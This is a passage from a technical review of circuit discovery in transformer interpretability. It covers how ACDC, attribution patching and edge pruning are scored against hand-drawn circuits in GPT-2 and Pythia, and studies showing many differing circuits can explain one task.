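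The docstring task allows a closer comparison, because Conmy and colleagues scored the hand-drawn edges and ACDC's edges in the same way.

| Circuit | Edges | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Heimersheim and Janiak's eight heads, all connections among them | 464 | −0.62 | 0.83 |
| Hand-drawn edges | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
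| ACDC, maximising logit difference | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

ACDC's 34 edges closely resemble the 37 drawn by hand. The search found the same five main heads and added head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak knew improved the score but left out of their diagram. Despite this agreement, both circuits are inadequate, because their logit differences are clearly negative, which means they favour a wrong argument on average. The 98-edge circuit did better on both measures than all 464 connections of the eight-head version, so the hand-drawn account was missing edges that matter.

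Conmy and colleagues also left heads 0.2 and 0.4 out of the hand-drawn list as irrelevant on this dataset. This is probably because the corrupted prompts change only the argument names, so the signals these heads send about the ":param" tokens and about position may be much the same on either prompt.

### How 26 heads became 1,041 edges

To turn the arrows between classes in Wang and colleagues' diagram into a list, Conmy and colleagues applied two rules:

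- Where an arrow joins two classes, connect every head in one class to every head in the other, through either the query input or both the key and value inputs.
- Add every connection between these heads and the MLP layers, and the connections to the model's input and output.

Under the first rule, the arrow from the four S-inhibition heads to the three name movers becomes 12 edges. The arrows from the seven duplicate token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads become 7 × 4 × 2 = 56 edges, because the key and value inputs count separately. Wang and colleagues selected each of those seven heads for its effect through one of the two inputs, so the rule alone adds half of the 56 edges.

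The second rule adds far more edges. The 26 heads have 567 possible connections from earlier MLP layers, counting queries, keys and values separately, and another 123 to MLP layers that receive their output. If the rule covers all of these, then 690 of the 1,041 edges on the "hand-drawn" list, or about two thirds, are connections that Wang and colleagues made no claim about.

The list works reasonably well as a circuit, with a logit difference of 3.24 on Conmy and colleagues' sentences, against 4.11 for the full model. It is much less reliable as a standard for scoring searches. It contains every pairing that an arrow in the diagram allows, whether or not the pair matters, which may be why Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges with little loss. It also leaves out any connection missing from the diagram, so a search that correctly found the connection from the name movers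 to the negative heads would be penalized for it.

The greater-than list required a different compromise because Hanna and colleagues had not specified what feeds the attention heads' queries. Connections to those queries from all earlier components would have made up more than half of the circuit, so Conmy and colleagues included only the ones from early MLP layers. A different choice would have changed the total of 262 connections and the share that ACDC recovered.

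Conmy and colleagues say openly that this "ground-truth" is "not 100% reliable", and that this limits what their comparisons can establish.

### Scoring a search against the list

A search returns a different circuit at every threshold, so Conmy and colleagues scored the whole range at once. For each threshold they calculated two rates:

true positive rate = listed edges kept / all listed edges

false positive rate = unlisted edges kept / all unlisted edges

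Plotting the fraction of listed edges the search keeps against the fraction of other edges it keeps gives a curve. The area under it is 1 if the search can keep every listed edge and no others, and about 0.5 if it orders the edges at random. The points on the curve were joined pessimistically, which lowers the areas.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares ACDC with two older methods that choose components instead of edges. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect.

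| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP | ACDC, using the task's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.972 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.589 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.461 |

ACDC has the largest area under the curve in every row when it uses KL divergence. When it uses logit difference or probability difference instead, as in the last column, its area falls to about chance level on two tasks. The 68-edge greater-than result comes from a run that used one of these two metrics. One threshold produced a small circuit with no false edges, but the curve over all thresholds was poor.

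Subnetwork Probing and HISP don't produce edges, so Conmy and colleagues counted every connection between two kept components as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues object to this conversion partly because it can make a correct ordering of the edges impossible. In the earlier two-component model with w = 0, A and B each read the input and write to the output, but B ignores A, so the true circuit has only the two edges from the input and the two to the output. A method that ranks components can keep neither component, one, or both, and keeping both adds the false edge from A to B. No threshold gives the right four edges, even if the method scores both components correctly.

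This handicap doesn't seem to explain ACDC's lead. When Conmy and colleagues scored the three methods on components, ACDC was still ahead on all three tasks. On the indirect object task it scored 0.880, against 0.842 for Subnetwork Probing and 0.668 for HISP.

The mismatch between ablations is a bigger problem. Miller and colleagues argue that overlap with a "ground truth" circuit is misleading if the people who identified it used a different replacement value from the search, as their X-Proportion example showed. Wang and colleagues tested their heads by substituting averages over control sentences, while ACDC inserts values from individual control sentences, so some disagreement between the two is expected even if neither made a mistake.

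### What later methods did with the hand-drawn edges

ACDC runs the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effect of all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass:

score of an edge = | (corrupted value − clean value) · gradient of the measure with respect to the edge |

Syed and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching, keeps the edges with the highest scores. It matched the hand-made lists better than ACDC did on the indirect object and greater-than tasks, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on the docstring task. The scores were poor estimates of the edges' true effects, explaining only 27% of the variance on the docstring task (R² = 0.27). So a method can match the list well without measuring individual edges accurately. Syed and colleagues also note that errors in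 human-found circuits add noise to the comparison, and that the test requires a task with a known circuit.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested whether a circuit that overlaps heavily with the hand-found one also reproduces the model's performance. The test ran the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the hand-found components, with every other edge corrupted. On a scale where the corrupted model scores 0% and the full model 100%, the circuit scored 0% on the indirect object task and 51% on greater-than.

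A circuit with nearly all the right components but the wrong edges failed completely. A third task, subject-verb agreement, showed how this can happen. Circuits found by edge attribution patching overlapped heavily with those found by exact patching but still failed, probably because they lacked one edge, from the input to the first MLP layer. The hand-found circuit for the indirect object task contains no MLP layers, so measuring overlap with it cannot reveal a missing edge to an MLP layer.

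Overlap may still be a useful measure, because a search that only has to preserve performance can drop the heads that work against the answer, and comparison with a careful manual study would reveal the omission. For this reason, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* suggests that overlap might measure completeness, but only if the manual circuit is itself complete, which is doubtful.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues use gradient descent to learn a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge, then round the weights to decide which edges to keep. Their circuit for a version of the indirect object task with many templates cut 98.8% of the edges and was as faithful as an ACDC circuit that cut 96.8%. In GPT-2 small, that leaves roughly 390 edges, compared with 1,040 in the ACDC circuit, which is about the size of the hand-drawn one. This suggests that the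 task needs fewer than a thousand edges, though it does not show which of the hand-listed edges are unnecessary.

Bhaskar and colleagues declined to score their edges against the manual circuits, on the grounds that the manual work had identified components and not the edges between them. They compared components only:

| Task | Edge Pruning | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.826 | 0.811 |
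| Greater-than | 0.925 | 0.960 |

Their reason is sound for the indirect object circuit. It is too strong for the greater-than circuit, whose connections Hanna and colleagues did test.

The 2025 MIB benchmark evaluates circuits without comparing them to hand-drawn ones. Mueller and colleagues test each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measure how much of the model's logit difference each circuit recovers. They summarise the resulting curve with two scores. One rewards high performance, and the other penalises any difference from the full model's performance, whether above or below it, so leaving out the negative heads does not improve a circuit's score.

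Mueller and colleagues count a component as all of its outgoing edges so that they can compare circuits made of components with circuits made of edges. By that rule, Wang and colleagues' 26 heads would count as 3,641 edges, about 11% of the model, before adding the MLP layers. Methods that select components did much worse than most of the edge methods in the benchmark, and Mueller and colleagues think the likely reason is that each component counts as so many edges.

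Mueller and colleagues check the methods against a known circuit in only one case, a small model that they trained to implement a circuit for the indirect object task. The best method's ranking of the edges had an area under the curve of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Exact patching of one edge at a time scored only 0.28, and they suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. On GPT-2 small, though, the same method came closest of all to reproducing the model's behaviour. Even when the correct circuit is known, then, a method's score for finding the right edges can disagree with its score for reproducing behaviour.

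Published circuits are still used to check automatic searches. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single program to prune edges in GPT-2 small on twelve tasks, then applied it to new tasks. In one test, the resulting circuits contained all 7 previously named components for predicting gendered pronouns and 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. The circuits had 628 and 480 edges, and a recovery rate doesn't penalize extra components. Khadka also treats agreement with the published circuits as a sign of the real mechanism, because people had found those circuits without using the program's reward. But Conmy and colleagues report that the researchers who published the pronoun circuit found it by running ACDC, so for that task the check compares one automatic search with another.

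### AI agents graded on published circuits

ACDC leaves people to explain what each component does, and AI agents have begun to take over that step. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. The agent received 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components in its circuit. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, ran patching experiments, looked at attention patterns and wrote a description, using about 14 tool calls on average. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged which published description each of the agent's explanations matched.

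The researchers tested the agent on six published analyses, including those of the indirect object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. Its descriptions often matched the human ones. A simpler system that wrote its descriptions in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results did about as well, so the agent gained little from designing its own experiments.

This may be partly because the model already knew the answers. The researchers found evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published findings for at least one of the six tasks, and that it could guess others from superficial cues without reasoning from the experiments. Papers, tutorials and code have discussed the indirect object circuit since 2022, so recent training data probably includes it, and a high score on such a task may reflect recall of the literature.

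The published descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. In a small Pythia model, earlier work had labelled head 2.6 a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent scored against the published label would lose marks for trusting its own experiments and gain them for repeating the paper.

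This grading does not cover connections between components. The agent starts from a finished list of components and returns a role for each, so even a perfect score would not show whether the list is right or which component reads from which. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose testing whether components with the same description can replace one another in the model. That test needs no published answer, so remembering one would not help an agent.

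## Whether a task has one circuit: agreement on heads, disagreement on edges

Scoring a search against a published circuit makes sense only if the task has one circuit. Researchers have mostly assumed this, writing of "the" indirect object circuit or "the" induction circuit. Since 2025, several groups have tested the assumption by searching one model for multiple circuits for the same task. Most found many, and these circuits differ far more in their connections than in their components.

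### Every circuit in a tiny network

Checking every candidate circuit is possible only in a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions. Their main example computes exclusive-or and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning subnetworks that always gave the right answer.

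To find what each circuit computes, they then listed the logic gates that each neuron's activations could represent, given what the neurons feeding it represent. A perfect circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, which gives this one network over 45,000 explanations. The median number of explanations was 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one explanation.

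These counts overstate the number of separate mechanisms. The definition allows a circuit that merely adds an idle neuron to a smaller one, and the test checks only the final answer on four inputs with a little random noise. A completeness test would probably remove many of the 85. Preferring the smallest circuit would not reliably identify a single mechanism, because two very different circuits can differ in size by one neuron. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters at all, since physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different entities and predict the same results. That defence helps someone who wants to predict or control a model, but not someone who claims that a particular connection is responsible for the model's behaviour.

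Enumeration is also possible in a pretrained language model if it is limited to a few units. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one with the intermediate step "Simba" and the answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and copied in their activations from a question whose answer is the intermediate step. In three models of roughly one to two billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had originally led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it had led by more. A narrow lead takes fewer neurons to overturn, which leaves more of the 12 available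 for a second set. Yavuz picked the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is only suggestive.

### Two circuits for the indirect object task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for several circuits that perform the indirect object task. They trained a mask that keeps or cuts each edge, and a cut edge sends zero. Training rewarded choosing the right name, keeping few edges, and breaking the model when the kept edges are removed. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

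| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Right name preferred, circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Right name preferred, circuit removed | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits have 96 edges in common. The usual measure of overlap divides the edges in both circuits by the edges in either:

overlap = 96 / 2,351 = 4.1%

Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the real overlap is about twice chance. On eight other tasks, including docstring completion, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

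The penalty accounts for only part of this. When Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times with different random starting points and no penalty, the circuits averaged 987 edges, but only 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. With the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit. ACDC also gave different circuits when they changed only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. With replacement values from corrupted prompts, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any run appeared in every run. With zeros, 302 of 6,951 did.

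Chen and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about sums. If the model's preference for a name is roughly a sum of contributions from many edges, and the right name only has to win by some margin, then many subsets of edges add up to at least that margin. GPT-2 small has so many subsets of a thousand edges that some pairs of subsets with few edges in common must give nearly the same total.

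### What a trained mask can show

Chen and colleagues conclude that the competing circuits are all present and active while the model runs normally. Their experiments show only that each subgraph can choose the right name when the signals from everything else are set to zero.

Their own removal test is evidence against two independent routes. In the earlier example of two parallel sub-circuits, removing one left the other fully working. Here, removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, but the model does no better than guessing. Either B needs the 96 edges it shares with A, or the other edges disrupt B once A is gone. In both cases, the intact model does not contain two self-sufficient copies of the mechanism.

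The smallest circuit they found illustrates the problem best. It has three edges:

1. from the input to MLP 0;
2. from MLP 0 to the value input of head 10.7;
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

With every other edge sending zero, the three-edge circuit prefers the right name, "Mary", 86.7% of the time. Yet it uses head 10.7, a negative name mover that suppresses "Mary" in the intact model. The circuit probably relies on how many times each name appears. Head 10.7 receives nothing through its query and key inputs, so it attends equally to all positions. It lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and "John" fills two positions where "Mary" fills one, so "John" loses more. If this is right, the three edges solve the task with a method that the full model doesn't use.

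Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, which fits this reading. Chen and colleagues also report that removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, which is harder to understand. Once 10.7 no longer writes directly to the output, its value input can affect the output only through the few components after it.

Two-option accuracy is also a lenient test, since guessing scores 50% and the circuit never has to produce a name. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning, which learns a weight for every edge, to measure how much this matters. They ran it repeatedly with two training goals and recorded the lowest overlap between any two of the resulting circuits.

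| Task | Training goal | Average edges | Lowest overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | right answer only | 320 | 6.4% | 98.7% |
| Indirect object | match all next-token probabilities | 499 | 34.0% | 97.0% |
| Docstring | right answer only | 1,749 | 10.9% | 99.8% |
| Docstring | match all next-token probabilities | 3,428 | 34.4% | 88.3% |

Requiring the circuit to reproduce the model's whole output distribution raised the lowest overlap on the indirect object task more than fivefold, to about a third. Chen and colleagues attribute this stability to the stricter goal, but they treat the looser goal as closer to the task. However, a circuit is supposed to describe what the model does, which includes producing whole distributions. The overlap is still low, so the stricter goal reduces the disagreement without ending it.

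The choice of sentences can make the test even easier to pass. When the sentences mixed both name orders, Chen and colleagues could not find a circuit above 80% accuracy that avoided all three of the edges listed above. When they searched each order separately, they found accurate circuits without those edges, and took this as evidence that no edge is essential. But with a single order, the indirect object is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can pass by picking the name in that position and ignoring which name repeats.

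Replacing activations with zeros also deletes signals that are the same on every prompt. In Yavuz's test on two-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while replacing their values with those from other questions left it almost unchanged. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needs, with no sign of anything specific to the question. A mask trained against zeros has to restore such constants, and there may be many ways to do it. The ACDC runs are consistent with this, since the edges common to every run made up 29% of all those selected with corrupted values and 4% with zeros.

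### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, whose copying circuits showed how much source-level tests can inflate a score, was designed mainly to test whether circuits that look different work differently. The researchers ran ACDC on each of the five Pythia models, using four ranges of word frequency and one mixed condition, with three fresh prompt samples per condition, for a total of 75 circuits.

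The table lists the average overlap between circuits from the same range and from different ranges. The last column concerns the edges that ACDC selected under one condition only. The researchers added these edges to the core common to all five conditions and measured how much accuracy rose on each kind of prompt:

carry-over = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

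| Model | Overlap, same range | Overlap, different ranges | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Changing the frequency of the words makes little difference to how much the circuits overlap, because most of the variation appears when ACDC is rerun on new prompts of the same kind. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three runs. Yet a circuit's score on another run's prompts was 99% to 102% of its score on its own. The edges that look specialised for rare words help almost as much with common words, so they do not carry out a computation reserved for rare words.

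The instability comes from borderline edges. ACDC has to keep some and drop others, and small differences between samples determine which. When the researchers ranked all edges by a separate gradient-based measure of importance, the core edges ranked well inside the cut-off for a circuit of that size, but 59% to 84% of the edges found under only one condition fell outside it.

A null result of this kind is convincing only if the method can detect a real difference, so the researchers built a task that has one. A single token at the start of the prompt determines the rule. Under one rule, the model must find the earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. They trained ten four-layer transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads of the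 later layers damaged copying but not recall from the memorised table, and ablating the MLP layers had the opposite effect. This showed, before any circuit search, that these six models had two separate routes.

| | Same rule, new prompts | Other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of edges | 0.79 | 0.21 (0.14 expected from size alone) |
| Accuracy when run on those prompts | about 100% | 58% |

The carry-over between rules was about −6%, so edges specific to one route gave no help on the other. The method can tell two mechanisms apart in a small trained model. It is unknown whether it would do so in a pretrained model, where the routes may be less cleanly separated. The copying circuits also don't distinguish token positions, so two frequency ranges could use the same edge at different positions and still appear to share it.

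The researchers distinguish three explanations for why circuits vary: the search may be unstable, several minimal subgraphs may pass the same test, or the model may contain several independent routes. They regard their evidence as direct support for the first two but only consistent with the third, which they could establish only by ablating several circuits together. Chen and colleagues' results should be interpreted the same way, and their removal test makes independent routes look less likely in GPT-2 small.

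### How far heads agree when edges do not

Components recur more than edges in the copying circuits. The edges selected under all five conditions, the common core, made up 27% to 74% of a circuit's edges, depending on the model, but connected 48% to 91% of its components. The heads that do the copying are among the most stable parts. In Pythia 1.4B, 25 heads attend from the last token to the answer, as expected of induction heads, and all 25 belong to the common core. Many of the edges that appeared under only one condition involve heads that attend to the start token or spread their attention widely.

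Part of this difference is arithmetic. Every head in GPT-2 small has between 412 and 434 edges, counting those that enter and those that leave. A random selection of 1,000 edges therefore includes about 13 from each head. Two such selections would almost certainly include all 144 heads and have only about 31 edges in common:

| | In both selections | In either selection | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
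| Heads | 144 | 144 | 100% |
| Edges | 31 | 1,969 | 1.6% |

If Chen and colleagues' two circuits involved the same heads, the overlap would be uninformative, because agreement on heads matters only when researchers select a small set of heads on their own merits. Work on the indirect object task gives some evidence of this kind. Nainani and colleagues found all the same heads on altered sentences, although some edges changed. An automatic rule also recovered nearly all of the manually chosen heads.

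*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines components directly across six tasks and five models of two to four billion parameters. For each prompt, the researchers took the top 10% of heads and MLP layers by estimated importance, then kept those that appeared for at least half the prompts. In the median case, this common set made up 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit. For individual MLP neurons, the figure was 3.9%.

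The agreement held across prompts but not across methods. Two methods of estimating importance gave component sets for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, while one method gave sets for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. The components identified as the circuit therefore depended more on the method than on the task. This matters for hand-found heads too, because path patching with a cut-off chosen by judgement is also a method, and a second team using a different method could reasonably find a different list of heads.

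### What it means for two tasks to share a circuit

In the small model with components A and B, the overlap between two tasks depends on the level of description. Suppose that one task uses the chain input → A → B → output, and that for another task A and B each read the input and write to the output separately. Both tasks use both components, so the component overlap is 100%. The chain has three edges and the other arrangement has four, and they share two of the five distinct edges, an overlap of 40%. Using only the chain for the other task would remove the edges from A to the output and from the input to B. The tasks therefore share components but not an edge-level circuit.

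*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares how GPT-2 Medium performs the indirect object task and Colored Objects, in which the model has to name the colour of an object mentioned earlier. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the tasks share about 78% of their important heads, but criticises the comparison for using one search per task and no statistical controls. The evidence about what the heads do is more persuasive. Induction and name mover heads did the same jobs in both tasks. The inhibition heads were also active on Colored Objects, but they sent the movers a noisy signal that didn't help. When the researchers intervened to make these heads behave as they do on the indirect object task, accuracy on Colored Objects rose sharply and the later heads changed as expected. The later heads could evidently use the same signal in both tasks,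 which the 78% overlap alone would not show.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared both components and edges in larger models that grade text for qualities such as grammar, similarity and sentiment. They took the 200 strongest edges for each task in Gemma-3-12B and found that any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, the tasks agreed less on edges but still used largely the same components. The top edges in that model also differed between two halves of the same data, which again looks as if several routes work and small differences decide which ones are selected.

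Feldhus and colleagues checked the shared part by setting its components to zero. Judgement collapsed, while in four of the five models performance on general knowledge questions fell no more than it did after removing a random set of the same size. The removed components were mostly MLP layers, and in three of the models they included no heads. Agreement on components in these models is therefore almost no evidence of agreement on heads.

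MLP layers also dominate the overlap in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, where they are not specific to any task. The paper compared the damage from ablating a task's own component set with the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' sets. The difference was 0.7 percentage points by one selection method and 5.4 by the other. If two tasks overlap because nearly every task needs the same MLP layers, saying they share a circuit tells the reader little about either task. Comparing heads alone, with the MLP layers left running, avoids this problem but leaves out much of the computation.

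*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), however, reports limited overlap between circuits for four arithmetic tasks and four linguistic ones, and each kind of circuit did poorly when run on the other kind of task. Two versions of an arithmetic task that differed mainly in the form of the input had similar circuits. The paper's circuits contained the top 2.5% of the model, while the study that found no specificity used the top 10% of components. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

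### Different prompts, different circuits

Some of the variation between circuits may arise because a model handles two kinds of prompt in different ways, rather than from noise or redundancy. In that case, a researcher who finds two circuits has described the model correctly, and the mistake is treating both kinds of prompt as one task.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed that a search can hide such a difference. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for one circuit on an equal mix of addition problems and entity-binding prompts, which ask what a particular box contains. The scores again run from 0 for the corrupted model to 1 for the full one.

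| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The mixed circuit appears highly faithful on both tasks, but 15% of its edges belong only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the entity-binding circuit. High faithfulness on a dataset therefore doesn't show that one mechanism handles the whole dataset.

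They then compared variants of the same task in three models, such as sentences with two people or three, active or passive wording, and names or single letters. For each pair of variants, they ran each circuit on the other's prompts and counted a failure only if the shortfall exceeded sampling noise. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. All nine pairs for repeating a sequence transferred both ways, which agrees with the copying results in Pythia. Of the seven indirect object pairs in GPT-2 small, six transferred one way and one in neither. A one-way transfer may mean only that one circuit contains the other, so the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms.

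Edge overlap was a poor predictor of whether a pair transferred. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate variation that a better method can reduce from variation it cannot. They improved how gradient-based searches score edges, and circuits found on different samples of the same template then agreed at least as well as before, and often better. Differences between templates remained. When they searched for one circuit per sentence on a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups of templates with almost no edges in common. They infer that a single comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways.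 This inference needs support from transfer tests like those Rai and colleagues ran, because the copying circuits in Pythia also differed a great deal but did the same thing. Wu and colleagues give one supporting case, in which they patched a circuit taken from another sentence to encourage plural verbs, and this encouraged singular ones instead.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) explains how circuits can differ between prompts while the heads stay the same. To find which earlier components caused a head to attend to a certain token, the method projects each earlier component's output onto the directions that the head's query and key matrices respond to, then removes the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. Each edge in the circuit is a specific signal from one component to another. The method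 needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so it can trace every prompt separately. A typical circuit for one indirect object prompt in GPT-2 small has about 85 nodes and 154 edges.

These circuits form clear families, divided mainly by the order of the two names in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia 160M. The same heads receive different signals in different families, corresponding to different ways of identifying the indirect object. When the task was posed in four languages, the models reused components, but the signals between them were often specific to a language, and related languages had more similar circuits. The method traces only what determines where heads attend, so it would miss differences in the information they then copy.

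The result for GPT-2 small fits the earlier evidence that the S-inhibition heads transmit the order of the names. Wang and colleagues averaged over templates in both orders, so their arrow from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers covers two signals that point to different places in the sentence. The 26 heads could be the right list for both orders even if the connections between them carry different signals. Such an edge-level description records that a connection exists in both orders, but it would have to give the signal for each order separately to capture the difference.
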